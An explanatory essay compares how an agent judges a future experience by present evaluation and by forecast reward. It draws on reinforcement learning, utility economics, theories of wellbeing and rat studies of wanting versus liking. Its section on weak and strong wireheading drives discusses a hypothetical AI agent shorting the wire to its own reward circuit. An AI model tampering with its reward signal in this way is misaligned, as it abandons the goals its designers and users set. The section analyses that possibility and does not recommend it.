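# Judging a future experience by present preferences or by its predicted reward

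## What are the two judgements, and how can they disagree?

People often choose between futures by imagining what they would experience in each. Someone deciding whether to move abroad, have an operation or try a strange food can judge the experience in two ways. She can notice how good or bad the thought of it seems to her now, given what she currently cares about, or she can predict how rewarding it will be when she is having it. For most choices the two judgements agree. They can disagree about addictive drugs, adaptation to illness and choices that change a person's tastes, and then her choice may depend on which judgement she uses. Parts of this problem have been studied in economics, psychology, philosophy and reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies agents that learn from reward.

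### A drug never taken

Suppose someone has never tried a certain drug. She has read about its effects on the brain and talked to people who use it, and she is confident that it would produce an enormous reward. She rates that reward at +80 on a toy scale where zero is neutral. But the thought of taking the drug repels her, and her reaction to it is −20 on the same scale.

Her two judgements are consistent. The +80 is a belief about herself, like her belief that pepper would make her sneeze, and it can be true or false. The −20 is her reaction to the prospect, and she could keep it even if she were quite certain that the drug would feel wonderful.

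Suppose that she sets aside the ordinary reasons to avoid drugs, such as damage to her health, the expense and the risk of arrest, and the thought of the experience itself still repels her. The example needs this assumption because if the −20 only added up those later drawbacks while the +80 covered the first hour, the two numbers would describe different things. They would conflict no more than when someone expects to enjoy a third slice of cake but refuses it because of the stomach ache that would follow.

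Real cases are less clear-cut, partly because the forecast can influence the evaluation. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has always avoided cigarettes because he does not want to get addicted, as he explains in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025; AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities about as broad as a human's). For someone who reasons this way, a higher forecast can make smoking look worse, since a very rewarding cigarette is the most likely to leave him wanting another.

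The example contains three quantities. The *present evaluation*, −20, is how good or bad the thought of the experience seems to the agent now. The *predicted reward*, +80, is the reward she explicitly forecasts from the experience. The *received reward* is what the experience actually produces, so it exists only if she takes the drug. It might be +80, or she might panic and get −40. A result of −40 would mean her forecast was wrong, which is a different problem from a forecast that conflicts with her present evaluation.

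Everyday life supplies milder versions. The figures below are invented, and only their signs and rough sizes matter.

| Experience | Present evaluation | Predicted reward | Received reward | How they compare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dinner with an old friend | +30 | +30 | +35 | All three roughly agree |
| Exercise on a cold morning | −15 | +25 | +25 | The thought repels, and the forecast is favourable and correct |
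| A feared operation | −70 | −10 | −10 | Both judgements are negative, but the dread is far larger than the forecast |
| A smoker's craving | +60 | +5 | +5 | A strong pull towards something from which the smoker expects little |
| The untried drug | −20 | +80 | None unless she takes it | Opposite signs |

The craving is the reverse of the drug case, because the person strongly wants an experience from which she expects little reward. Psychologists who distinguish wanting from liking have this sort of case in mind. The patient who dreads the operation may well go through with it, because she is choosing a whole plan that includes getting better, and she can find that plan appealing without finding the operation itself appealing.

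People say "I didn't want to exercise, but I did it anyway". In an earlier essay, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), Byrnes replies that such a person must have found a way of thinking about the plan that made it appealing on balance. He uses "desire" for everything that leads an agent to do one thing rather than another, so his reply is close to true by definition. But it does show that a present evaluation depends on how the person thinks about the plan. The same run can seem bad as "getting out of a warm bed" and good as "keeping up my training". The future drug user might likewise have more than one number, depending on how she pictures the evening, so the single −20 is a simplification.

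### Reward, value function and world model

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that it tends to get more reward in future. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes a kind of agent that also plans ahead and has two learned parts that are easy to confuse.

One is the *world model*, which predicts what will happen: if I drop this ball, it will bounce. In a sophisticated agent it covers the agent itself as well as its surroundings. The other is the *value function*, which scores situations and plans. In the standard mathematical treatment the score estimates the sum of the rewards still to come,

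V = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …],

where each r is the reward at one future step and E stands for the average over the ways things might turn out. (Many versions also count distant rewards for less than near ones.) The agent has to learn this function from the rewards it has actually had. On Byrnes's description it cannot put hypothetical questions to the source of its reward and get an answer; it finds out what is rewarding by watching what happens when it does things. His example is a film he expected not to enjoy a second time and then liked even better.

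The −20 is the output of the agent's value function, while the +80 is a fact, or supposed fact, in its world model, stored alongside what it knows about bouncing balls. Textbooks call the value function a prediction of reward, and training does push it towards being an accurate one, so the two numbers can sound like competing forecasts. For an agent of this design, it is more useful to distinguish them by which part of the agent they belong to. An agent can hold both because new information reaches the two parts by different routes. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes writes that if someone tells him the capital of Uganda is Kampala, his world model changes and his desires stay the same. If he tries a new activity and finds it very pleasant, he acquires a new desire. He adds that a new fact can still alter a decision, because decisions depend on what the agent expects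 to happen as well as on what it wants.

So received reward corrects the value function. If an agent gives some outcome 10 points of desire and the outcome then brings −5 points of reward, learning shrinks the gap by lowering the desire. The woman in the drug example has no such gap to learn from. She only believes there would be one, and she can hold that belief for years without it making the −20 much less negative.

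Reward in this sense is a training signal, and its definition doesn't require it to feel like anything. A chess program can learn from a reward of 1 for each win whether or not it feels pleased. Byrnes argues in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* that brains have something like a reward function, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, which lie below the cortex. Pain lowers the reward, and eating when hungry raises it. Byrnes does not equate this signal with pleasure. In the 2021 essay, he writes that feelings of pleasure have "a complicated relationship" with it. Someone who predicts a reward of +80 has therefore not necessarily predicted +80 of pleasure.

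### Decision utility and experienced utility

Economics has its own, older version of the distinction. When Jeremy Bentham wrote about utility in 1789, he meant pleasure and pain. Economists later used the word for the weight an outcome carries in a person's decisions, which they infer from the person's choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, called the modern sense *decision utility* and Bentham's *experienced utility*, and argued that economists needed both. They also developed a formal theory for adding up experienced utility over time.

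Their opening example, which they credit to the economist Paul Romer, concerns a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. The right one works normally, but the left one shocks him when he takes out the toast, and his gasp shows that it hurts. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. The two toasters therefore have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

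Economists had given two reasons for ignoring experienced utility. The first was that nobody can observe or measure a feeling. The second was that measurement is unnecessary, because rational people who want pleasant experiences will choose them, and their choices will reveal everything worth knowing. The toaster example answers the second reason, since the man has a normal wish to avoid pain but his choices reveal nothing about the shock. In answer to the first, Kahneman and colleagues compare pleasure with felt temperature and loudness, which are just as private and which psychologists have measured for decades. They also point out that people's ratings of sugar solutions and electric shocks vary in an orderly way with the strength of the stimulus, and that the pattern is similar from person to person.

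They also define *predicted utility*, a person's beliefs about the experienced utility of an outcome. The economists' three terms nearly match the three quantities in the drug example. Predicted utility corresponds to predicted reward, and experienced utility to received reward, except that experienced utility is defined as how things feel. Decision utility is close to present evaluation, but economists infer it from choices, and a person can find a prospect attractive or repellent without ever being able to choose it.

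In the toaster example, the amnesiac's evaluation and forecast agree, but neither accounts for the shock. In the drug example, the woman's evaluation and forecast disagree, yet her forecast could be exactly right. Agreement between the two judgements is therefore weak evidence that either is accurate, and disagreement alone does not show that either is mistaken.

### Three senses of trust

Asking whether she should "trust" the −20 or the +80 could mean asking any of three questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

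She may want to know which judgement is better *evidence* of what the experience will be like. The +80 is the obvious choice because it is a prediction of the experience, although people can be wrong about their own futures. The −20 may also be evidence, depending on where it came from. If a man has been sick on three ferries and shudders at the thought of a fourth, his reaction is worth considering, even if he has persuaded himself that the trip will go well. If he picked up the shudder from a film, it is much weaker evidence.

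She may instead want a *guide to action*, in which case accuracy about the experience is only part of what matters. Someone who throws out food because the smell disgusts her is following a good rule, whatever the food would have tasted like. Byrnes can accept that cigarettes might prove very rewarding and keep avoiding them without being inconsistent.

Or she may be asking *what makes the experience good or bad for her*. Her present preferences might help determine this, as votes determine who wins an election. The drug would then be bad for her at least partly because she does not want it, even if the forecast of +80 is accurate. Alternatively, her preferences might only be evidence of a good that exists independently of them, as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. The −20 could then be mistaken. The forecast is only evidence of the reward she would receive, but that reward might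 be what makes the experience good, or it might only be further evidence of what does.

People switch between these senses in everyday arguments. Someone who says "You'd love it, so you should try it" moves from evidence to action without explaining why loving it is what counts. "I don't want it, so it would be bad for me" assumes that a person's preferences help determine what is good for them. Kahneman and colleagues are careful to limit their analysis to cases where "a separate value judgment" has made experienced utility a relevant criterion, and they decline to endorse Bentham's view that pleasure and pain rule human action.

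### Theories of wellbeing

Philosophers use "wellbeing" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech, to mean what is good for someone for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives pleasure and friendship as possible examples. Money, by contrast, is good for people as a means to other things, and Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) calls such goods instrumental.

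The usual classification of theories of wellbeing comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and has three families. *Hedonism* holds that wellbeing consists only in how good one's experiences feel. *Desire theory* holds that it consists in getting what one wants. *Objective-list theories* hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. These goods often include knowledge and friendship, and may include pleasure. The classification remains the standard starting point, but *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against it and proposes a broader one, and G. E. Moore and T. M. Scanlon have challenged the notion of wellbeing itself.

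None of the families simply endorses one of the two numbers. A hedonist will care about the +80 only so far as reward goes along with pleasure, and only as a small part of a lifetime's total, since in Parfit's wording what is best for someone on this view is what would make his life happiest. A desire theorist has a reason to take the −20 seriously, because it reflects what the woman wants now. But Parfit's version of the theory is about fulfilling a person's desires throughout his life, and if she took the drug she might soon have a strong desire for more of it. Desire theorists have to decide whether that later desire counts, and for how much. On an objective-list theory, both numbers could be irrelevant. The drug might be bad for her because of what it would do to her friendships or her grasp of reality, even if she came to want it and enjoyed every dose.

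None of the three definitions includes reward in the sense of a signal that trains an agent. Someone could hold that a high reward signal is good for an agent in itself, but that claim would need its own defence.

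## How does an agent come to judge an experience it has not yet had?

The woman in the drug example has never taken the drug, so her evaluation of −20 must come from other experiences it reminds her of, perhaps a painful injection or an evening with people who were high. Reading that the drug feels wonderful barely changes this number, because her value function changes in response to the reward she actually receives.

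### The learning rule

The best-known rule of this kind, temporal-difference learning, makes a small correction each time the agent moves from one situation, s, to the next, s′, and collects a reward r on the way. The agent first works out its *prediction error*:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

V(s) is the score that the value function gave to the situation the agent has just left, and V(s′) is its score for the situation the agent has reached. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The sum r + γV(s′) is usually a better estimate than V(s), because it includes a reward that has actually arrived. If δ is positive, things went better than the value function had predicted. The agent then corrects the old score by a fraction α of the error:

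V(s) ← V(s) + αδ.

In the drug example, let s be taking the drug. The reward is 80, nothing of value follows (so V(s′) = 0), and the learning rate α is 0.2. The error at the first dose is 80 + 0 − (−20) = 100. A fifth of that is 20, which raises the evaluation from −20 to 0.

| Dose | Evaluation before | Prediction error | Evaluation after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −20 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 80 | 16 |
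| 3 | 16 | 64 | 28.8 |

Each dose closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so after n doses the evaluation is 80 − 100 × 0.8ⁿ, or about 69 after ten. The learning rate is invented, and the results depend a good deal on it. With α = 0.5, the first dose alone would raise her evaluation from −20 to +30.

The rule does not use her forecast of +80, because r is the reward that actually arrives. Reading ten more papers about the drug would therefore not produce the error of 100. Byrnes has described being in roughly this position with cocaine, which he has never taken. He is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, but he is more or less indifferent to the thought of taking it. He points out that people become addicted to cocaine by using it, not by reading about it.

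The term γV(s′) spreads value backwards to whatever comes before a reward. Suppose the woman has now taken three doses and always collects the drug at a friend's flat, which she used to find neutral. The flat gives her no reward, but it leads to the drug, which now has a value of 28.8. With γ = 0.9, the error on her next visit is 0 + 0.9 × 28.8 − 0 = 25.9, and the flat's own value rises from 0 to about 5. Dopamine neurons in animals change in a similar way during learning. *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* describes how they respond at first to an unexpected reward and later to the signal that comes before it.

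### When a belief can change an evaluation

Beliefs leave evaluations unchanged under this rule, but that claim needs qualifying for agents that can also reason. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) distinguishes two ways of valuing the future. A *model-free* agent stores values built up from past experience and looks them up when needed. These values are available at once, but they reflect only how good an outcome has been and carry no information about what the outcome will be. A *model-based* agent uses its world model to predict what would happen and then values the outcomes, which takes far more computation but can take new information into account.

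If the woman were a model-based planner and used her forecast of +80 as the value of taking the drug, she would take it. So the example depends on Byrnes's design, in which only experienced reward can train the value function in a lasting way, and does not follow from reinforcement learning in general.

Even in that design, the separation is incomplete. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* allows that an agent may think through a plan, notice that its value function and its forecast of reward differ, and adjust one to fit the other. Something similar seems to happen in people. In *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar (2022) gave healthy volunteers a two-stage decision task and asked them to rate an irrelevant feature they had seen along the way. Rewards changed the ratings, as a simple learning rule predicts, but the changes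 also depended on whether the person should have chosen that action, given how the task worked. The volunteers' understanding of the task therefore affected what they learned from a reward. But they did receive rewards, so the experiment gives little reason to think that a belief about a reward nobody has received could have the same effect.

### Desires, and the process that edits them

Byrnes describes his kind of agent more intuitively as one that understands the world and acts on its desires, but starts out with none. A much simpler process, which he jokingly calls a demon, edits the agent's desires whenever they differ from the reward, to narrow the gap.

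The process cannot identify what caused the reward, so it has to rely on a crude rule, such as raising or lowering the appeal of whatever the agent is thinking about at that moment. This rule can change the appeal of the wrong thing. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett describes feeling butterflies in her stomach on a date and thinking she was falling in love, then finding out that she was coming down with flu.

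Together, the agent and the editing process tend to collect more reward over time, and in that sense the whole system maximises reward. But the agent itself pursues its current desires, which are whatever the edits so far have left it with. Byrnes complains that even experts talk as though such agents make their plans in order to maximise future reward.

The editing process works only from reward, yet it can leave the agent wanting things other than reward. Byrnes gives three considerations that help explain this, and the easiest to see is timing. If credit goes mainly to what the agent was thinking about just before the unexpected reward, then the sight of the food or the friend at the door is a good candidate for that credit, while the reward signal arrives a little too late.

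He also argues that a desire which already predicts a reward keeps rivals out. A child learns early that eating sweets is rewarding. Years later she learns that certain signals in her brain accompany the same pleasure. Suppose that the prediction is a sum of two weights, one for sweets and one for brain signals, and that both share the same error:

δ = r − (w_sweets + w_signals).

If the reward is 50 and the weight on sweets has already reached 50, the error is zero, and the weight on brain signals stays at zero however often the sweets and signals occur together. She knows that the signals predict reward but feels no pull towards them. Psychologists call this *blocking* in animals. Once a light reliably predicts food, an animal learns little about a tone that the experimenter adds later.

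Byrnes also suggests, more tentatively, that brains may favour some kinds of explanation over others. Rats readily connect a taste with later nausea and a sound with an electric shock, but they are bad at connecting a taste with a shock or a sound with nausea. A similar bias towards simple features of what an agent senses would make it less likely to adopt explanations that involve an abstract idea such as "my reward signal".

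### Weak and strong wireheading drives

None of this rules out a desire for reward itself. An adult has a concept of feeling good, and now and then she will be thinking about it when an unexpected reward arrives. The concept then gets some of the credit for the reward. *Wireheading* means producing the reward signal directly instead of the things it was meant to track. The term comes from experiments with electrodes in the brain. In Byrnes's terms, an agent with a *weak wireheading drive* wants more reward, other things being equal, while one with a *strong wireheading drive* cares about nothing else.

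A toy equation makes the difference clearer. Let the woman's evaluation of the drug be

evaluation = c + w × (predicted reward),

where c covers everything else she cares about and w is how much she cares about reward as such. If c is −30 and w is 0.125, her evaluation is −30 + 10 = −20, as in the example. Now her forecast does affect her evaluation, because more predicted reward is one of the things she wants. But if someone persuaded her that the drug would bring twice the reward, she would move only to −10. She would need a w above 0.375 before a forecast of +80 made the drug attractive. An agent with a strong drive has no c at all, and its present evaluation always has the same sign as its forecast.

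Byrnes thinks that nearly all humans have something like the weak drive but not the strong one, although he is unsure how closely the wish to feel good corresponds to a wish for the reward signal. He expects the same of artificial agents built this way. He thinks the strong drive is easy to avoid, because the editing process needs to have credited something other than reward only once. He thinks the weak drive is much harder to avoid completely.

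A critic challenged this picture in an online discussion with him, using the example of an agent that receives reward whenever someone presses a big red button. The critic argued that a very dim agent will be just as happy with videos of the button, which look the same to it. A somewhat cleverer agent will want the real button pressed, but one a little cleverer still will realise that a wire runs from the button to its own reward circuit, and will turn its attention to the wire. The critic doubted that anyone could tune an agent finely enough for it to stop at the button. They conceded that people do care about real things, but perhaps only because evolution did that part of the learning before they were born.

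Byrnes replied that the videos are no problem for an agent that keeps learning, since it would get no reward after watching one and would lose interest. For the wire, he was willing to assume an agent that knew all about wiring and had a drawer full of similar buttons in the basement. Such an agent judges the plan to short the wire using the value function it has before trying it. By that standard the plan is bad, because it would destroy what the agent values most and leave the agent no longer caring about it. The agent has made no factual mistake, so it would have nothing to correct if it were more intelligent. Byrnes added that he likes to think he is fairly smart, and he doesn't want to take highly addictive drugs.

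The reply counters the claim that intelligence is enough to turn an agent towards its own reward, but it gives less assurance that the agent will stay as it is. Byrnes accepts that an agent which shorted the wire once would want to do it again, and in the numerical example above a single dose wiped out an aversion of 20 points. An agent might short the wire the first time without wanting to, either by accident or because its learning algorithm explores by trying random actions, as many do.

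The critic also asked whether it matters what the agent learns first. Byrnes's own argument about rivals suggests that it does. The child's taste for sweets kept out a taste for brain signals because the sweets came first. An agent that understood its reward circuit from the beginning would lose that protection and have to rely on timing and on whatever biases its designers had given it. (Formal results on agents that could change their own reward function also turn on whether the agent judges the change by its present standards.)

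### Carruthers on imagined options

For Byrnes, the −20 is a learned guess about something that has not happened. The philosopher Peter Carruthers describes the same moment differently in his unpublished manuscript *Liking versus Wanting*. On his account, people who decide by *prospection* picture the options and like or dislike each one to some degree. The picture of a future event goes into the same networks below the cortex that produce liking for an event happening now, and the person experiences the imagined option as good or bad without needing to think the word "good". The brain can add up these responses and compare them, which lets people choose between options as different as a holiday and a new sofa.

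This brings present evaluation much closer to received reward than Byrnes's account does. If the woman could picture the effects of the drug perfectly, the networks would receive roughly the same input as they would from the drug, and the thought would please her roughly as much as the dose. She can't, because she has never felt them. She can picture the needle and the state of the people she has seen using the drug, and she dislikes both. So Carruthers can also explain the −20, but he would attribute it to the limits of her imagination, whereas Byrnes would say that her value function has not been trained on the drug's actual effects.

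On Carruthers's view, a sufficiently vivid description might change her evaluation, but on Byrnes's she would have to take the drug, although a weak wireheading drive may give her forecast some influence.

Carruthers thinks that people form some goals because they like the thought of something, and others by a more direct route that bypasses liking. As evidence for the direct route, he describes playing one more game of solitaire during a break from writing, even though he is bored with the game, expects no enjoyment from winning and does not mind the thought of going back to work. His main example is addiction.

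### Rats that want what has always disgusted them

Experiments on rats can test both accounts, because a change in an animal's body can make a familiar experience good or bad overnight. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, put rats in a chamber where a metal lever sometimes came out of the wall with a sound, and salt solution was then squirted into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube. The solution was 9% sodium chloride, about three times as salty as seawater, and it made the rats gape in disgust. A lever on the opposite wall signaled a sugar solution, and a third lever signaled nothing. The rats received the solutions whether or not they pressed the levers.

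After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall. Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with two drugs, deoxycorticosterone and furosemide, which together mimic the body's signals of severe salt deficiency. The rats had never been in that state before. The next day they presented the levers again, this time without any solution.

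When the salt lever appeared for the first time, the rats went to it within seconds, sniffing and nibbling. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day, and all of them stayed within 8 centimetres of it. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever did not change and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing, so the injections had not simply made them more active or more attracted to levers in general. When they tasted the salt solution again later that day, they showed signs of pleasure, such as sticking out the tongue, 40 times as often as on any previous day. Tasting it did not make the lever any more attractive. Once their sodium levels had recovered, the lever lost much of its appeal, although they had not tasted the strong solution again in the meantime.

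The experiment was small (the statistics imply about a dozen rats), but the effect was large and has precedents. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang et al., 2009) describes earlier studies in which rats had tasted salt mixed with something bitter or sour. Once they were short of salt, the rats sought out the bitter or sour liquid and drank it even though it no longer contained salt.

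The temporal-difference rule cannot produce this result by itself. Suppose training has left the salt lever with a value of −60. The injections involve neither the lever nor salt, so the value is still −60 when the lever next appears, and the rat should back away. Because no salt solution follows, the error is 0 + 0 − (−60) = 60, and the value rises to −48 and next time to −38.4. The rat should gradually become less afraid of the lever, but the value can only approach zero, never pass it. Treating the state of the body as part of the situation s doesn't help much, because the rat has never met the lever while short of salt. It has either no stored value for that situation or one carried over from when the salt was disgusting.

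A planner that relied on memory would also have forecast the experience wrongly. Dayan and Berridge point out that a rat working out the consequences of the lever would arrive at salt, and that all its memories of intense salt were nasty. The rat's immediate attraction to the lever, however, matched what the salt would be like. A forecast is usually better evidence about a future experience than a present evaluation is, but here the present evaluation reflected the current state of the rat's body, which its memories did not.

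### How need enters the evaluation

Part of the explanation is that reward itself depends on need. In a video game the program hands out points, but Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, point out that nothing in nature does this for an animal, which has to work out for itself how rewarding a taste is. They favour a theory in which reward is the amount by which an event brings the body closer to a desired level, or set point:

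reward = (distance from set point before) − (distance after).

A rat might have a sodium set point of 100 and receive a squirt of salt that adds 10. If the rat is at 100, the squirt moves it from 0 to 10 away from the set point, for a reward of −10. If it is at 70, the distance falls from 30 to 20, for a reward of +10. Recordings of dopamine neurons fit this pattern. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that a salty taste normally pushed the activity of these neurons in rats below its resting level, but after salt depletion the same taste produced peaks larger than those for sugar.

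That accounts for the reward the rats received when they finally tasted the salt, but they had approached the lever before tasting anything. They must have combined what they had learned, that this lever means salt, with what their bodies needed. The psychologist Frederick Toates proposed such a combination in the 1980s, according to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*. *Reward Bases* (2024) gives a simple mathematical form of it. The agent learns a separate value for each type of reward and adds them up with weights that depend on its current state:

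V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

If V₁ is the expected amount of salt and the lever predicts one unit of it, a weight of −60 makes the lever repulsive and a weight of +40 makes it attractive (these figures are again invented). The switch is immediate because the agent has nothing new to learn. The model also fits a finding that *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (Robke, Arbab and colleagues, 2024) confirmed. When rats have eaten their fill, their dopamine response to a food signal drops before they have had a chance to connect the signal with unwanted food.

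Byrnes gives his own version in the fuller form of his account, where the editing process trains many separate predictions, such as whether a plan will lead to eating salt, alongside the overall desires. The hypothalamus and brainstem combine these predictions by inherited rules, and can give salt more weight when the body is short of it. This lets the account explain the rat's new desire for salt, but it also partly supports the critic of the red button. The desire came partly from machinery that evolution built, and the rat's own history of reward would have steered it away from salt.

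Carruthers's account doesn't need this addition. If the lever makes the rat think of salt, and the thought reaches the networks that respond to real salt, the rat should like what it imagines, because those networks are already in a salt-starved state. Consistent with this, over 80% of the rats made facial movements of pleasure when they saw the lever alone.

Byrnes has suggested, although he doesn't favour the idea, that earlier learning could explain the result. Laboratory rats may sometimes have been slightly short of salt, and their ordinary feed contains some. They could have learned, to a small degree, that salt is good when they lack it, then applied that lesson to a much stronger solution. Robinson and Berridge regard the deficiency as completely new to their animals. Ruling out earlier learning would take rats raised from birth on a more tightly controlled diet.

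### Rats that have to taste before they change their minds

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that, unlike in the case of the salt lever, animals often do not want what their bodies currently need. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (2022) describes one of their experiments, in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for a sugar solution. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty. Switching to the action that earned the liquid would have helped the rats, but they did so only if they had previously had a chance to drink the sugar solution while thirsty. Psychologists call this *incentive learning*.

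Hunger works the same way. In Balleine's 1992 study, as recounted in *Animal emotion*, rats that were not hungry learned to press a lever for an unfamiliar food, either high-protein pellets or a starchy solution. He then made some of them hungry and tested them all when pressing no longer delivered food. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others. A further group of rats, which had already eaten one of the foods while hungry, did adjust their pressing. Conversely, rats that learn to press while hungry keep pressing at the same rate when full, until they have tried the food on a full stomach. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* (2018) reports incentive learning in mice, with groups of 5 and 11 animals.

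The rats tasted the food away from the lever, so a stored value for pressing the lever would not have changed. They must have learned a new value for the food and then used their knowledge that the lever produces it. The simple learning rule therefore cannot explain the result, although it also predicts that an evaluation changes only after the animal has had the experience. The rats behaved like planners who knew what their action would bring but relied on memory to estimate how good it would be. Dayan and Berridge suggest that the salt experiment may differ because an animal choosing an action recalls how much it enjoyed the outcome in the past, whereas its response to a signal such as the salt lever depends directly on its current needs.

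Carruthers's account has difficulty explaining this finding. If a thirsty rat imagines the sugar solution and the image reaches the networks that produce enjoyment, the rat should start to favour the action that earns the solution without having to taste it. He could answer that a rat at a lever imagines very little. In his manuscript, he claims only that prospection is especially important in humans and present to some degree in other animals, so lever-pressing experiments may be poor evidence about how a person imagines a holiday.

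Byrnes attributes the difference to how far away the outcome is. The salt followed its lever within seconds, and the rat only had to wait, whereas a rat that presses for food has to walk to a tray and push open a flap. He suggests that predictions of particular bodily sensations fade over a few seconds or a few steps, while the learned overall appeal of a plan can reflect outcomes much further ahead.

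Balleine's study contains some evidence for this. Rats that had learned to press the lever while hungry and were now full kept pressing it but did not open the flap. Rats that had learned while full and were now hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. Within the same session, then, each rat's flap opening, the action nearer the food, matched its current hunger, while its lever pressing still matched its hunger during training. The smell of food at the flap might explain this, but Dickinson and Balleine's group tested the point more carefully in 1995 and again found that tasting mattered more for distant consequences. Even so, the salt and thirst experiments differ in the substance and the bodily need as well as the delay, so comparing them can't show which difference is responsible.

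According to Byrnes, a person's feeling about a distant plan can leave out a reaction that will be strong close up. Dickinson gives an example from a holiday in Sicily. He ate some watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine that evening and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to buy more watermelon, which seemed an excellent idea until he was near enough to see the stalls and began to feel queasy. When he put a piece in his mouth, he gagged. Byrnes has since said that his explanation is too simple for humans, because some of their bodily reactions occur further in advance. After that mouthful, for example, just thinking about watermelon could presumably make Dickinson feel sick.

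## Are reward, pleasure and wanting the same thing in the brain?

The woman in the drug example forecasts a reward of +80, which could mean several things. Strictly, reward is the signal that would train her value function, so she would be predicting how much the drug would raise her later evaluations. Most people would take the number as a prediction of pleasure. She might also mean that she would want the drug very badly once she had tried it. Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, divide reward along the same lines, into learning, liking and wanting, and argue that the three can vary separately.

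The ambiguity matters if the training signal, pleasure and craving don't always rise and fall together. Suppose a dose would give her a training signal of 80 and a pleasure of only 30, and leave her with a craving of 90 a week later. The pleasure gives her some reason to take the drug, but the craving is more of a warning. The training signal measures only how much the dose would change her.

### Wanting and liking in rats

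Many researchers once took dopamine to be the brain's pleasure chemical. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has argued since the 1990s that its main function is to produce wanting. Testing this requires separate measures of wanting and liking in an animal that can't talk. Wanting is easier to measure, because a rat that wants something will try to get it. Berridge measures liking by watching the animal's face. Rats, monkeys and human infants all stick out their tongues and suck their lips at pleasant tastes, as he and the philosopher Richard Holton explain in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice* (2013). The method works only for tastes, and it records a reaction that may not come with a feeling. Its advantage is that the rat doesn't have to work for the food.

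Researchers destroyed 98% of the dopamine neurons in two regions of rats' brains, the nucleus accumbens and the neostriatum. The rats stopped eating, even when pleasant food was freely available, and would have starved if the researchers had not fed them through a stomach tube. But when food was put in their mouths, their faces showed as much pleasure as before. They could also still learn. After a food they had liked made them sick, they reacted to it with disgust, as normal rats do. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) concluded from such evidence that dopamine produces neither pleasure nor learning. They proposed that it gives rewards *incentive salience*, a pull that makes the animal pursue them. Berridge calls this pull wanting, and it doesn't require any belief that the thing is good.

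Raising dopamine has the opposite effect on effort and again does not change liking. Cindy Wyvell trained rats to press a lever for sugar and, separately, taught them that a certain sound meant free sugar. She then injected amphetamine, which greatly increases dopamine release, into the brains of some rats and an inactive substance into the brains of the others. Judging by their facial expressions, both groups liked sugar equally, and they pressed the lever equally often in silence. When the sound played, both groups pressed more, although no sugar was available. The amphetamine rats pressed more than four times as often as they had in silence, and over 50% more than the other rats did during the sound. Their extra pressing started and stopped with the sound.

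Holton and Berridge argue that a change in expectations can't easily explain this result. Both groups had learned the same thing about the sound, and the amphetamine rats didn't work harder for sugar when the sound was absent. Expectations could still explain the result if the drug exaggerated whatever prediction the sound triggered. The experiment doesn't fully exclude that, but the drug would have had to do this without changing what the rats expected from the lever.

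Studies of people give similar results. Patients with Parkinson's disease, whose dopamine systems are impaired, rate the pleasantness of sugar normally. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a separate review, finds that changing dopamine doesn't reliably change liking in animals or humans. *Liking versus Wanting* describes older experiments in which patients could press a button to send a brief current to an area deep in their brains. They pressed it almost continually, sometimes to the exclusion of everything else, yet they showed little sign of enjoyment and mostly reported an urge to press it again. The current may have caused strong wanting with very little pleasure.

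Liking depends more on the brain's opioids, chemicals related to morphine. Susana Peciña and Berridge injected an opioid drug into rats' brains and found a spot of about one cubic millimetre in the nucleus accumbens where the drug increased facial signs of pleasure when the rats tasted sugar. In much of the surrounding tissue, the drug made the rats eat more without making them like the sugar more.

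Even so, Holton and Berridge say that whatever increases liking in the brain typically increases wanting too, although liking can arise without wanting under some conditions. In an example from Carruthers's manuscript, stimulating the brain's liking area makes an animal enjoy its food more without making it eat more. Holton and Berridge say that the opposite, wanting without liking, is frequent in addicts.

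### Desire and prediction

Someone could accept all this and still think wanting is a kind of forecast. On a popular theory, dopamine carries the prediction error from the learning rule, so a surge means things are going better than expected. An addictive drug that releases dopamine would then create a false record of how good the drug was, and the addict would pursue it because, at some level, she expected pleasure.

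In *Separating desire from prediction of outcome value*, Berridge (2023) argues that desire is more than a prediction of gain. He grants that the two usually match closely enough to be easily confused, but argues that they have different mechanisms in the brain, and that incentive salience can make an animal desire an outcome that it remembers as bad and predicts will be bad. The salt-deprived rats that rushed to the lever fit this description.

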